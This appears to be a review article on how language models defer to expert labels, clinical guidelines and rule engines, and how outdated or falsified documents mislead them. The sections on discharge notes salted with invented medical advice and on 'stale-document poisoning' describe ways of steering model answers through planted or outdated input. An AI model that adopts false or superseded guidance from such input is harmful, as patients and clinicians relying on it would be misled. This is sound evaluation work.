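| Grok-4.5 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |

The effects are in a sensible direction in every row, so these models responded to more than the word "specialised". The size of the effects is harder to justify. The warning that the expert may be wrong cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals by more than four-fifths. Since any expert may be wrong, that warning adds little information unless the person who wrote it had a particular reason for doubt. A good record is real evidence, but it raised the model's reversals by only one point.

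The table also combines good and bad reversals. If a hospital attached the warning to every entry in its list, it might prevent the assistant from deferring too much in some cases, but also stop it from correcting its own mistakes. An instruction to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change was more selective. Across three commercial models, it cut the number of right answers abandoned from 171 to 76, while the number of mistakes corrected rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument.

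### Experts who are right more often than the model

Tang and Lin's specialist always contradicted the model, so if a model's first answers were 90% right, the specialist was wrong 90% of the time. Real experts do much better and don't dispute every answer. In the break-even ratio, *a* is the model's accuracy on disputed answers, which may be far lower than its overall accuracy.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a real expert is right on 950, with independent errors. They disagree on 140 questions, of which the expert is right on 95 and the model on 45. The model's accuracy on disputed questions is therefore 32%, and the ratio needed to justify deferring to the expert falls from 9 (900/100) to 0.47 (45/95). If the model always deferred, it would get 50 more questions right.

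If an anonymous source with 70% accuracy replaces the expert, it and the model disagree on 340 questions. The source is right on 70 of them and the model on 270, so the model should keep its own answer. A reasoner that knew these track records and applied the posterior-odds rule would therefore always defer to the expert and never to the anonymous source, which is a label effect of 100 percentage points. Measured effects of a few points are not too large in themselves, and for a real expert they could be much too small.

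The accuracy losses are still a reason for caution with systems that create disagreement deliberately, such as by having a second model argue against every answer. Because the second model objects to right and wrong answers alike, its objections carry little information about which answers are wrong, and calling it a specialist doesn't make them more informative.

### Discharge notes and Reddit posts

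Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested whether models accept false medical advice more readily when it appears in clinical documents. Their study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026, put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, instead gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three kinds of text used in the study. Two doctors inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to treat bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Doctors also picked 140 posts containing health misinformation from public forums and checked a set of invented clinical cases. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated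 medical information.

In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that language models accepted false medical advice 46.1% of the time in discharge notes and 8.9% of the time in Reddit posts. The gap isn't purely an effect of the label, because the notes and posts contained different claims. Myths that circulate on Reddit have probably attracted public corrections that a model could have learned, but nobody would have rebutted the recommendations in the notes, which two doctors had just made up. Clinical language can't be the whole explanation either, because the invented clinical cases also had a low acceptance rate.

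The researchers came closer to isolating the label's effect by repeating the same claims with an added endorsement. Models accepted claims in the discharge notes and the invented cases more often with a statement that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them, but this endorsement made little difference to the forum posts. A statement that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 points on average. The models may have responded to the appeal to popularity as a textbook fallacy. An appeal to a clinician's experience is harder to dismiss because it is sometimes good evidence.

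Larger models accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% on average, and those with over 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, accepted 10.6%. A *Lancet* commentary, reprinted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, points out that models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. A hospital therefore can't assume a medical model will be better at spotting a mistake in a medical document.

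### Statistics that can't be right

A source can seem expert without being labeled as one. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then asked the models for their best estimate. In one scenario, the number was the share of customers a company keeps. An analyst's estimate differed from everyone else's, and the researchers changed only how the analyst described the work.

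In the sound version, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and estimated 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 78%. In the impossible version, the interval ran from 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require data from about eight million accounts. The researchers scored the analyst's influence as 0 if the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources and 1 if it matched the analyst's.

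Across three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with sound statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and 0.48. Much of the analyst's influence came from describing a suitable method. Adding impossible statistics increased it further, by about 74% as much as adding sound ones did. But when the analyst described a method that didn't suit the question, it had little more influence than a figure given alone.

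When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The models could do the check but mostly didn't when asked for an estimate. Part of this difference must come from the instruction, since asking for a review invites criticism, and the models also criticised every sound message. In a marketing scenario with a subtler impossibility, they rarely found the flaw even when asked for a review, so they seem to have lacked the skill there.

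In Pradhan and Goley's results, telling Claude Opus 4.5 to verify the statistics lowered the analyst's influence by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were sound. This is more selective than the blanket scepticism they conclude the instruction produces. Other models were less selective, and the analyst's influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell slightly more when the statistics were sound than when they were impossible.

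The experiment also varied whether the sources had a conflict of interest. In some chats, the bank analyst who gave a favourable figure had also priced the company's earlier funding round. The main results average over these disclosures, so they don't show whether models discount a source with something to gain. They do suggest that a polished description of methods could give an interested party more influence than its evidence deserves.

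### Researchers the user has spoken to

Sometimes the expert source is already in the input and the user cites other experts against it. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the US National Climate Assessment, a climate science review that Congress requires. Each finding in the assessment has a confidence rating of low, medium, high or very high. The researchers treated those ratings as correct, though official bodies can publish disputed claims.

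Nineteen open models, none with more than 32 billion weights, had to choose the rating for each of 770 findings. Some prompts gave only the finding. Others added the assessment's summary of the evidence, then its account of what remains uncertain, then its explanation of the rating. In one kind of challenge, the user said several researchers supported a different rating.

| Model | Finding only, no challenge | Finding only, user cites researchers | With evidence | With uncertainties too | With the explanation too |
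|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

The model that fell from 52.9% to 4.3% may have had little knowledge to abandon. The assessment rates 53.9% of these findings "high", so a program that always answered "high" would have beaten all three models in the first column. A model that is guessing has good reason to defer to researchers. The last column is more worrying, because the models still chose the wrong rating at least 41% of the time when the input contained the assessment's own explanation of its rating.

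The wording probably made this worse. The user's message ended by asking the model to rate the finding accordingly, so a model that complied might have been following that instruction instead of evaluating the evidence.

Some models did worse when the input included the account of uncertainties. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned the finding more often, and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 26.9% with the finding alone to 11.7% with the evidence and uncertainties. Adding the explanation of the rating raised it to 47.3%. Good clinical guidelines also describe where their evidence is weak. If a doctor mentions a colleague's contrary opinion, that description might make an assistant more likely to give up the guideline's recommendation, unless the input also explains why the committee reached its conclusion despite the weak evidence.

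### When a label deserves weight

Tang and Lin accept that it can be rational to change one's mind because of an expert label, if the label is evidence of reliability. The strength of that evidence depends first on who attached the label. If only the hospital's pharmacists can edit the dose database, and the software marks each entry with the name of the pharmacist who approved it, the name shows that someone qualified checked the dose. But if the same name appears in a user's message or an uploaded document, anyone could have typed it. The model receives similar text in both cases, so the builder has to indicate which labels the system has verified.

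The label should also count for more when the expert knows something the model doesn't. In Tang and Lin's test, the specialist had only been asked the same question, and the excerpt was supposed to answer it, so the model had more reason to reread the excerpt than to defer to the specialist. If the expert gives an argument the model can check, the result of the check should matter more than the expert's title, as with the impossible confidence interval.

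When a pharmacist settles a sample of conflicts to check how often the list is right, counting entries with and without a named approver separately would show whether those with a name are more accurate. If entries with a named approver are right in 90% of conflicts and entries without one in 60%, the assistant should treat them differently. If both are right in 75%, the name is no reason to prefer one entry to another.

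## What guidelines and rule engines add to a model's answers

Real guidelines are usually right, unlike the false passages in many of the earlier experiments. Researchers measure how much a guideline helps by asking the same model the same questions with and without it. Comparing two different products, only one of which has the guideline, can't separate the guideline's effect from the model's.

### Five models and a cancer guideline

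*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on the German guideline for oral cavity carcinoma (mouth cancer). Five models answered 50 questions from memory, then again with five passages that a search program picked from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't one of the five, scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 against a reference answer taken from the guideline. It also marked answers containing invented or false content. The researchers didn't tell it which answers were written with the passages.

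| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | False content without | False content with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

With the guideline, accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, and the share of answers with false content fell from 42% to 4%. The gap between the best and worst models also narrowed, from 0.78 points to 0.14.

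The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, partly because both models started near the top of the scale. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, all five models clearly improved, and GPT-5's score rose from 4.08 to 4.72. In a pilot with 20 questions about a second guideline, on a jaw disease, the average gain was 1.07 points.

Three surgeons also rated the answers and found almost the same average gain, but they could tell which answers came from a model with the guideline. When Vollmer and colleagues asked them to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time, even though the researchers had deleted the citations. Their expectations may therefore have affected their ratings. The automated judge agreed closely with the surgeons, but this is weak evidence for the gain if the judge shared their bias. The judge wasn't simply giving longer answers higher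 scores, because answers with the guideline averaged 264 words and those without it averaged 484. The measured rate of false content also depends heavily on the rater. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, while the judge flagged 36%.

A more basic limit is that the reference answers came from the guideline, so the test treats the guideline as 100% reliable and a model couldn't lose marks by over-deferring to it. The results show that models report a guideline much better when they are given it, which Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising. How much patients would gain depends on how often the guideline is right, and this edition dated from 2021.

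### When the search misses the right passage

In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to two German guidelines, one on narrowed carotid arteries and one on acute stroke. Two specialists rated answers to 85 questions without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested both with and without the guidelines, got 20.0% of answers correct without them and 57.6% with them. Its wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%, and the remaining answers were incomplete or slightly inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the guidelines, at 70.6% correct.

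With the guidelines available, the four models gave 50 wrong answers in total, and the researchers traced 40 of them to the search. Sometimes the search returned passages about surgery on the artery when the question was about stents, or a table that had become unreadable when a program split the document. Only eight wrong answers came from misreading a suitable passage, such as getting an age threshold wrong. In a separate test with 384 questions, the same search method found the right passage 74.7% of the time.

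The models never received the text they should have followed, so these failures look like under-deference only if one counts wrong answers alone. Making the models more deferential wouldn't help, and might make them follow the passage about the wrong procedure. Vollmer and colleagues found a similar limit when they skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline. Its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96, with no false content.

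Builders can also limit the search to sites they trust. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Perplexity, a search assistant built on language models, on 130 questions. Each version answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only two sites with guidelines and journals from the American Academy of Neurology. Because both conditions had sources, the comparison shows the value of better ones.

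The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, from 80% to 88% for the middle one, and from 81% to 89% for the version that reasons before answering. It cut the basic version's wrong answers by about a third but hardly changed the number for the other two, whose gains came from fixing incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers. The questions came from the Academy's own guidelines, so the restriction limited the search to where the answers were. A hospital that limits its assistant to a site that doesn't cover the question would not see this gain.

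Weaker models seem to benefit most from this kind of filtering. When the basic version cited at least one non-professional page, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a better rating halved. Masanneck and colleagues found no clear link between source type and answer quality for the reasoning version.

### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

All the Perplexity versions did better on factual questions, which ask for a recommendation directly, than on patient cases, where the model has to work out which recommendation applies. This was true with or without the restriction.

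In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between identifying a guideline's recommendation and following it. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a model write a conversation for each one in which a clinician applies it to a patient. In one task, the tested model read the whole conversation and identified the recommendation and the title of the guideline it came from. In the other, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the tested model wrote the next reply. A judging model then checked whether the reply was consistent with the recommendation.

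| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B recognised almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 applied nearly three times as many. Of 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, GPT-5 recognised 86.9%, more than usual, but applied 61.3%, slightly less than usual.

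Some of the gap comes from the design. A model can recognise a recommendation it never learned because the conversation states it, so the first column overstates what models know. The last column may understate what they can apply, because a sensible clinician might ask another question before making the recommendation. But the judge sometimes gave too much credit, as when it marked GPT-4o as having recommended tebentafusp, a specific cancer drug, when the reply had mentioned only immunotherapy in general.

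The tested models also had no guideline in their input, so Tan and colleagues didn't test whether supplying one closes the gap. A search program would face part of the same problem, because it has to detect that a guideline applies before it can look it up. A doctor may describe an 80-year-old with failing kidneys without mentioning a guideline.

### How a rule engine works with a model

A model with the right page in its input still has to apply the page's conditions correctly. A rule engine does this for the model. In an invented example, the hospital's pharmacists set a maximum of 30 mg a day, lowered to 20 mg for patients over 65 unless a specialist has approved the full dose.

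1. The pharmacists and a programmer write the rule as explicit conditions, and check it on cases whose answers they know.
2. When a doctor asks about a patient, the model reads the notes and fills in a form with two fields: the patient's age, and whether a specialist has approved the full dose (yes, no or not recorded).
3. The program applies the conditions to the form. If the patient is 65 or younger, or a specialist has approved the full dose, the limit is 30 mg. Otherwise it is 20 mg.
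4. The model writes the reply, giving the limit and the conditions that led to it.

For an 80-year-old, the program returns 30 mg if a specialist has approved the full dose and 20 mg otherwise. If the notes don't say whether a specialist approved it, the assistant should ask the doctor. For a 50-year-old, the program returns 30 mg either way, so the assistant doesn't need to ask.

The third step does not use the model's own answer, so the system defers fully to the pharmacists' rule. The model's memory can still affect the result if the model guesses a missing field instead of marking it as not recorded.

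### Running a guideline instead of reasoning through it

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this division of labour with a system called MedDEx. A small model reads a patient's record and fills in fixed fields. A program calculates anything the guideline defines by formula, such as the stage of a lung cancer, and follows the guideline's branches to find the treatments it allows. The model then writes the plan, choosing among those treatments if more than one remains.

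The most direct comparison used lung cancer cases, each belonging to one of nine treatment scenarios. Lu and colleagues gave the model and the program the same patient information, including the correct stage, and compared their choices with the scenarios implied by clinicians' actual plans.

| How the system chose the scenario | All cases | Cancers that had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
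| Model with the guideline's entry rules as well | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Giving the model the text of the rules helped a great deal, but making it reason about them didn't help further. With step-by-step reasoning, the model put cases in the right broad group as often as the engine did, 94.2% of the time, but often chose the wrong scenario within the group. The engine's figure is below 100% even though it follows its rules exactly, perhaps because clinicians departed from the guideline or because the program that extracted scenarios from their plans misread them.

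The benefit varied between benchmarks. On MEGA-CDP, which covers 440 guideline decision trees, MedDEx with the model Qwen3-8B reached the reference conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the model. On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions, its lead was less than half a point, because the rules often left several options open and the model had to pick one. It still needed only 2 model calls per case there, compared with about 21 for a system in which several models discuss the case. Retrieving passages from the guideline did worse than a single plain prompt on both benchmarks.

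All the tested models had 7 or 8 billion weights. The much stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether those two models could have applied the guidelines unaided.

MedDEx keeps a guideline's decision logic in a separate rule engine, while MedGuideX, another 2026 system, builds it into the model itself. This removes the need for an engine, but when the guideline changes, developers would presumably have to retrain the model rather than edit a rule.

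### Exceptions to exceptions

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) examines stronger models. All three authors work at Aethis, which makes a rule engine for eligibility decisions. They studied rules in which one exception cancels another, and wrote a fictional law on spacecraft crews as a test. Under this law, an applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission.

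If A is having the hours and licence, B is being 60 or over, C is an orbital mission and D is having 1,000 hours, an applicant meets the requirement when

A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but satisfies D, so the answer is yes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly each time. The Claude models seemed to apply the experience exemption as if it depended on age.

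Opus 4.6 did worse overall when its prompt included a warning about exceptions. Across 68 cases, its wrong rejections fell from 7 to 4, but its wrong approvals rose from 0 to 20. By April, with the original prompt and under the same name, Opus 4.6 got 67 cases right, up from 61. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The rule engine got all 68 right both times, but the answer key came from the engine's own rules, so its score shows only that it applies them consistently.

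The researchers then used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions that they hadn't written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case and the engine applied the rule. They chose three of the tasks, with 99 cases, because the rules have several parts, such as the American rule on hearsay evidence. They drew the other six at random.

| System | 99 cases with multi-part rules | Other 850 cases | All 949 cases |
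|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, with Sonnet 4.6 extracting facts | 96 | 804 | 900 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 88 | 791 | 879 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 | 796 | 871 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 | 506 | 595 |

The fairest comparison is with Sonnet 4.6 alone, since the same model read the cases both times. The engine added 29 right answers, 21 of them in the 99 multi-part cases, and made little difference on the rest. GPT-5.4's low total is mostly due to trouble with the prompt format, so it is weak evidence of how well that model applies rules.

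Even the 21 extra answers call for some caution, because Simpson and colleagues adjusted the engine's instructions using other cases from the same tasks, while the models without the engine received LegalBench's standard prompts. For the three tasks they chose themselves, they separated the test cases from the practice cases only after adjusting the instructions, so they may have practiced on some of the test cases.

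### Wrong facts and wrong rules

The engine still got 49 of the 949 cases wrong. It applies conditions exactly, so those mistakes must come from the facts it received, the way someone wrote the rule, or errors in LegalBench's answers.

Lu and colleagues measured how much wrong facts matter by giving the same program worse input. With the complete MedDEx form, the program chose the same scenario as the clinicians 67.0% of the time. With a free-text summary and a cancer stage that the model had guessed, agreement fell to 24.7%. Reading the record is also hard. With Qwen2.5-7B on English records, MedDEx got the full stage exactly right in only 26.9% of cases, compared with 10.2% for the next best method.

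Small error rates add up when a rule needs many facts. If a rule depends on five facts and the model extracts each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time. Not every error changes the result. Recording an 80-year-old as 82 doesn't affect the dose, but recording a specialist's refusal as an approval would raise it from 20 mg to 30 mg.

A system can require the model to support each fact with a quotation, and have a program check that the quotation appears in the notes. This catches invented facts, but not cases where the model quotes a real sentence and misunderstands it. The check can also be too strict. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, reports a test in which a small model extracted 60% of values correctly on its own but only 45% in the combined system,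 because the quotation check rejected correct values.

A model that misreads a guideline may get some patients right and others wrong, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake for every patient it covers. If the programmer types "65 or over" where the pharmacists wrote "over 65", every 65-year-old without a specialist's approval gets a limit of 20 mg instead of 30 mg. Errors are just as consistent if the guideline changes and nobody updates the rule. This makes the harm wider, but one good test case can expose the error and one correction can fix it.

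### Who gets the last word

The invented dose rule gives the program the final decision, but there are other ways to divide authority. Handschuh and colleagues describe thirteen patterns, mostly drawn from applications of their own rule engine, FrameX. Three of the patterns directly address who decides when a model and a rule might disagree.

In *Model Proposes, Rules Dispose*, the model suggests an action and the rules allow it, refuse it with a reason or narrow it. If the model proposes ordering 30 mg for the 80-year-old, the program refuses and returns the reason, and the model can propose something else, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model can't override the limit, but this pattern also gives it no way to stop a dose that the rule allows and the notes suggest is dangerous.

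*Fail-Safe Union* lets either the program or the model stop an action. The designer ranks the possible outcomes by caution, such as release, hold and block, and the system follows the most cautious verdict. If the program would release an order for 20 mg but the model finds a letter reporting that the patient fainted on that dose, the system holds the order. If the model fails to respond, the system treats that as a verdict of hold. This works best where too much caution does little harm. When a patient needs a drug urgently, a held order may do as much harm as a wrong one. Every extra checker also adds its own false alarms.

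The figures for this pattern come from a hackathon, and Handschuh and colleagues didn't rerun them. In one entry, a payment system handled 500 artificial invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. It paid 178 of those 300 when it used the model alone, 89 when it used programmed checks alone, and none when it used both. Using both also held up 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier run on different invoices, before the team added more checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices.

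*Division by Competence* sends difficult cases to a person. The rules decide every case they cover. If they leave a case undecided or contradict each other, the model writes an assessment, which goes to a pharmacist as a note and does not decide the case. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases go to a person, which fits the earlier finding that models can be confident and wrong about doses. The researchers have not measured the effect of any of these three patterns separately.

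They also describe a fault they call *Silent Rule Override*, in which other code changes a model's verdict before it reaches the rules. In one system they examined, a model judged whether a person had answered a question clearly. A separate function changed some of its "unclear" verdicts to "yes" or "no", and recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the model. The rules then worked correctly from verdicts the model hadn't given, and the record of the decision didn't show the step that had determined it. In a hospital, a function that changed "not recorded" to "yes" would have the same effect. The remedy is to write any such correction as a rule, so that it appears in the explanation of the result.

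### When the model alone does as well

Combining a model with rules isn't always worthwhile. Handschuh and colleagues compared a combined system with a model that had the rules in its prompt, using artificial intake interviews of different lengths. With up to 48 questions, the prompted model was right in at least 58 of 60 runs, about as often as the combined system. It was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96, while the combined system made no mistakes in 770 runs. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone got all 12 runs right at less than half the cost.

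In a test with simulated callers to a medical phone line, the combined system at first got 243 of 280 runs right, while the model alone got 274. All the combined system's errors came from one fault in how a judging model interpreted callers' answers. The researchers found the fault in the recorded verdicts, and fixing it raised the score to 278. On new callers, the two approaches did about equally well.

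A dose list with one or two conditions may therefore not need an engine if the search finds the right entry and the model is strong. An engine is easier to justify when a protocol has dozens of branches, when the hospital has to run a small model on its own computers, or when a pharmacist needs to see which condition produced the 20 mg dose.

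## Sources that were right and have gone out of date

When guidance changes, either a source or a model's memory can become outdated. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of Australian clinical rules, contains an example of each. It put 142 questions to 28 models, with and without the text of the rule that settles each question. The example of outdated memory concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models were wrong without the rule, 25 of them giving the earlier Australian recommendation, and all 28 were right with it.

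Another question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should have preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein's answer key gave ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review. The Australian guideline had cut the minimum from ten years to five in 2020. Nineteen models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein found the mistake and corrected the key in October 2026. An assistant told always to trust the document would have answered this question wrong, although the same rule would have given the right answer to the vaccine question.

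### When guidance stops applying

Guidance is superseded when newer guidance or law replaces it. Its validity boundary is the date or condition at which it stops applying, and you can't tell this from its publication date. From 1984, under a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case, American courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024. Textbooks from 1990 and 2023 that had described the doctrine correctly went out of date that day, the first after 34 years and the second after about one.

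Medical advice seldom changes on a single day. Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers, which slow the heart, routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists this among the standard recommendations that guideline bodies later withdrew or narrowed. These bodies usually revise their advice after new trials, each on its own schedule, so whether a source is out of date depends partly on which guideline a hospital follows. It also depends on the patient, since an old page that is out of date for people whose hearts pump normally could still be correct for others.

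A recent source can also go out of date quickly. An answer published on January 1, 2025, about a Vietnamese father's leave after a caesarean birth quoted the 2014 social insurance law word for word. It was right until July 1, when a new law took effect. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), which links such answers to dated versions of the laws they cite, found that 36% of 78,361 answers cite at least one law no longer in force. Most of those 28,540 answers cite a law that was in force when they were written, but 8,116 cite one that had already lapsed.

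### A right answer and an outdated document

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often outdated documents mislead a model on questions it can answer correctly without them. They collected 317 reversals, which are questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each, they used dated official sources to write one document supporting the old answer and one supporting the new. They first asked each model the questions with no document, and kept only those it answered correctly. If the model no longer answered correctly when given the outdated document, they called the answer poisoned. The rate of poisoned answers is nearly the same measure as the rate of over-deference, except that it also includes unclear replies.

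On the medical questions, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's without any instruction to trust it. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

The higher figures partly measure how closely the models followed that instruction. The lower figures are better evidence about ordinary use, though they come from only about 50 questions per model. The documents were very short, each containing little more than a year and a recommendation. A real guideline would contain more clues to its age and more argument for its advice.

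Ahmed and colleagues then tried larger models and the other subjects. In these tests, they described the outdated document in the prompt as the most current one and told the models to follow it.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 61.8% | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.5% | 61.1% | 25.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
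| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.6% | 34.7% | 16.7% | 41.2% |

Larger models did no better overall, and in medicine they did worse. Without help, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject. When given a single outdated document, it no longer gave the right answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly. It lost far fewer correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), but those samples are small.

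When six open models received the up-to-date medical document, each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly, and they corrected 97 to 100% of the mistakes they had made without it.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own and all 87 with current documents. Outdated documents overturned 58 of its 64 correct answers, leaving 6, assuming they never corrected a mistake. The model therefore does better with documents than without them as long as fewer than about 28% of the documents are outdated (23 ÷ 81). That threshold applies only to questions where the guidance has changed, because an old document does no harm elsewhere.

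Full-length reference pages have a similar effect on newer models. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference for clinicians. They found 140 topics with substantive changes and wrote 630 patient scenarios that tested those changes. Without a document, seven Gemini models produced plans that matched the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. Giving them the new edition raised this average by 15.0 points, while giving them the old edition lowered every model's score. Gemini models also wrote and graded the scenarios, which could affect the absolute scores but would hardly explain why the new edition raised them and the old edition lowered them.

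### The same document on two dates

In the main poisoning test, the current and outdated documents gave different advice, so the models might have been reacting to the advice rather than its age. Ahmed and colleagues removed that difference using 50 reversals for which official sources made clear when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document, question and answer options twice, once with a date when the document still applied and once with a later date when it no longer did.

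The score was how often the model gave the old answer before the boundary minus how often it did after. A model that always switched would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score zero.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary stated in a sentence | Boundary stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
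| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The large models hardly reacted to the date until the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, and then they switched almost perfectly. Some of the failure in the first column is understandable. If a hospital's list is from 2023 and the doctor asks in 2026, a model that hasn't learned of a change to the limit can't tell from those dates whether there was one. Once the prompt states when the old advice stopped applying, the model only has to compare two dates, though the small models still had difficulty with that.

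A model that labels a document as outdated may still follow it. In a separate prompt, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded. When Llama was then instructed to follow the document, it got 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without the document wrong.

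The researchers also tested whether the model's internal representation of the date was driving its answer. A model represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers ran the same prompt with an early date and a late date, then copied the numbers at the date's position from one run into the other. The model's preference between the two answers shifted toward that of the run the numbers came from. Copying the numbers at the document's own date changed almost nothing.

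That result is less striking than it sounds, because copying the numbers at the first layer is nearly the same as retyping the date. The researchers learned more by following the effect through the later layers and finding that the components carrying it also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models seem to use a general ability to compare, rather than a special mechanism for recognizing when guidance expires. The test used 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model had shown the right preference on both dates.

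### Ranking documents by date

A retrieval system can try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues gave a search program one current and two outdated documents for each question, and reordered its best four results by

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document contains wording about replacing earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. When the dates were correct, using recency reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. For GPT-4o on legal questions, poisoning fell from 70% to 61%. In all four comparisons, more than half of the answers were still poisoned.

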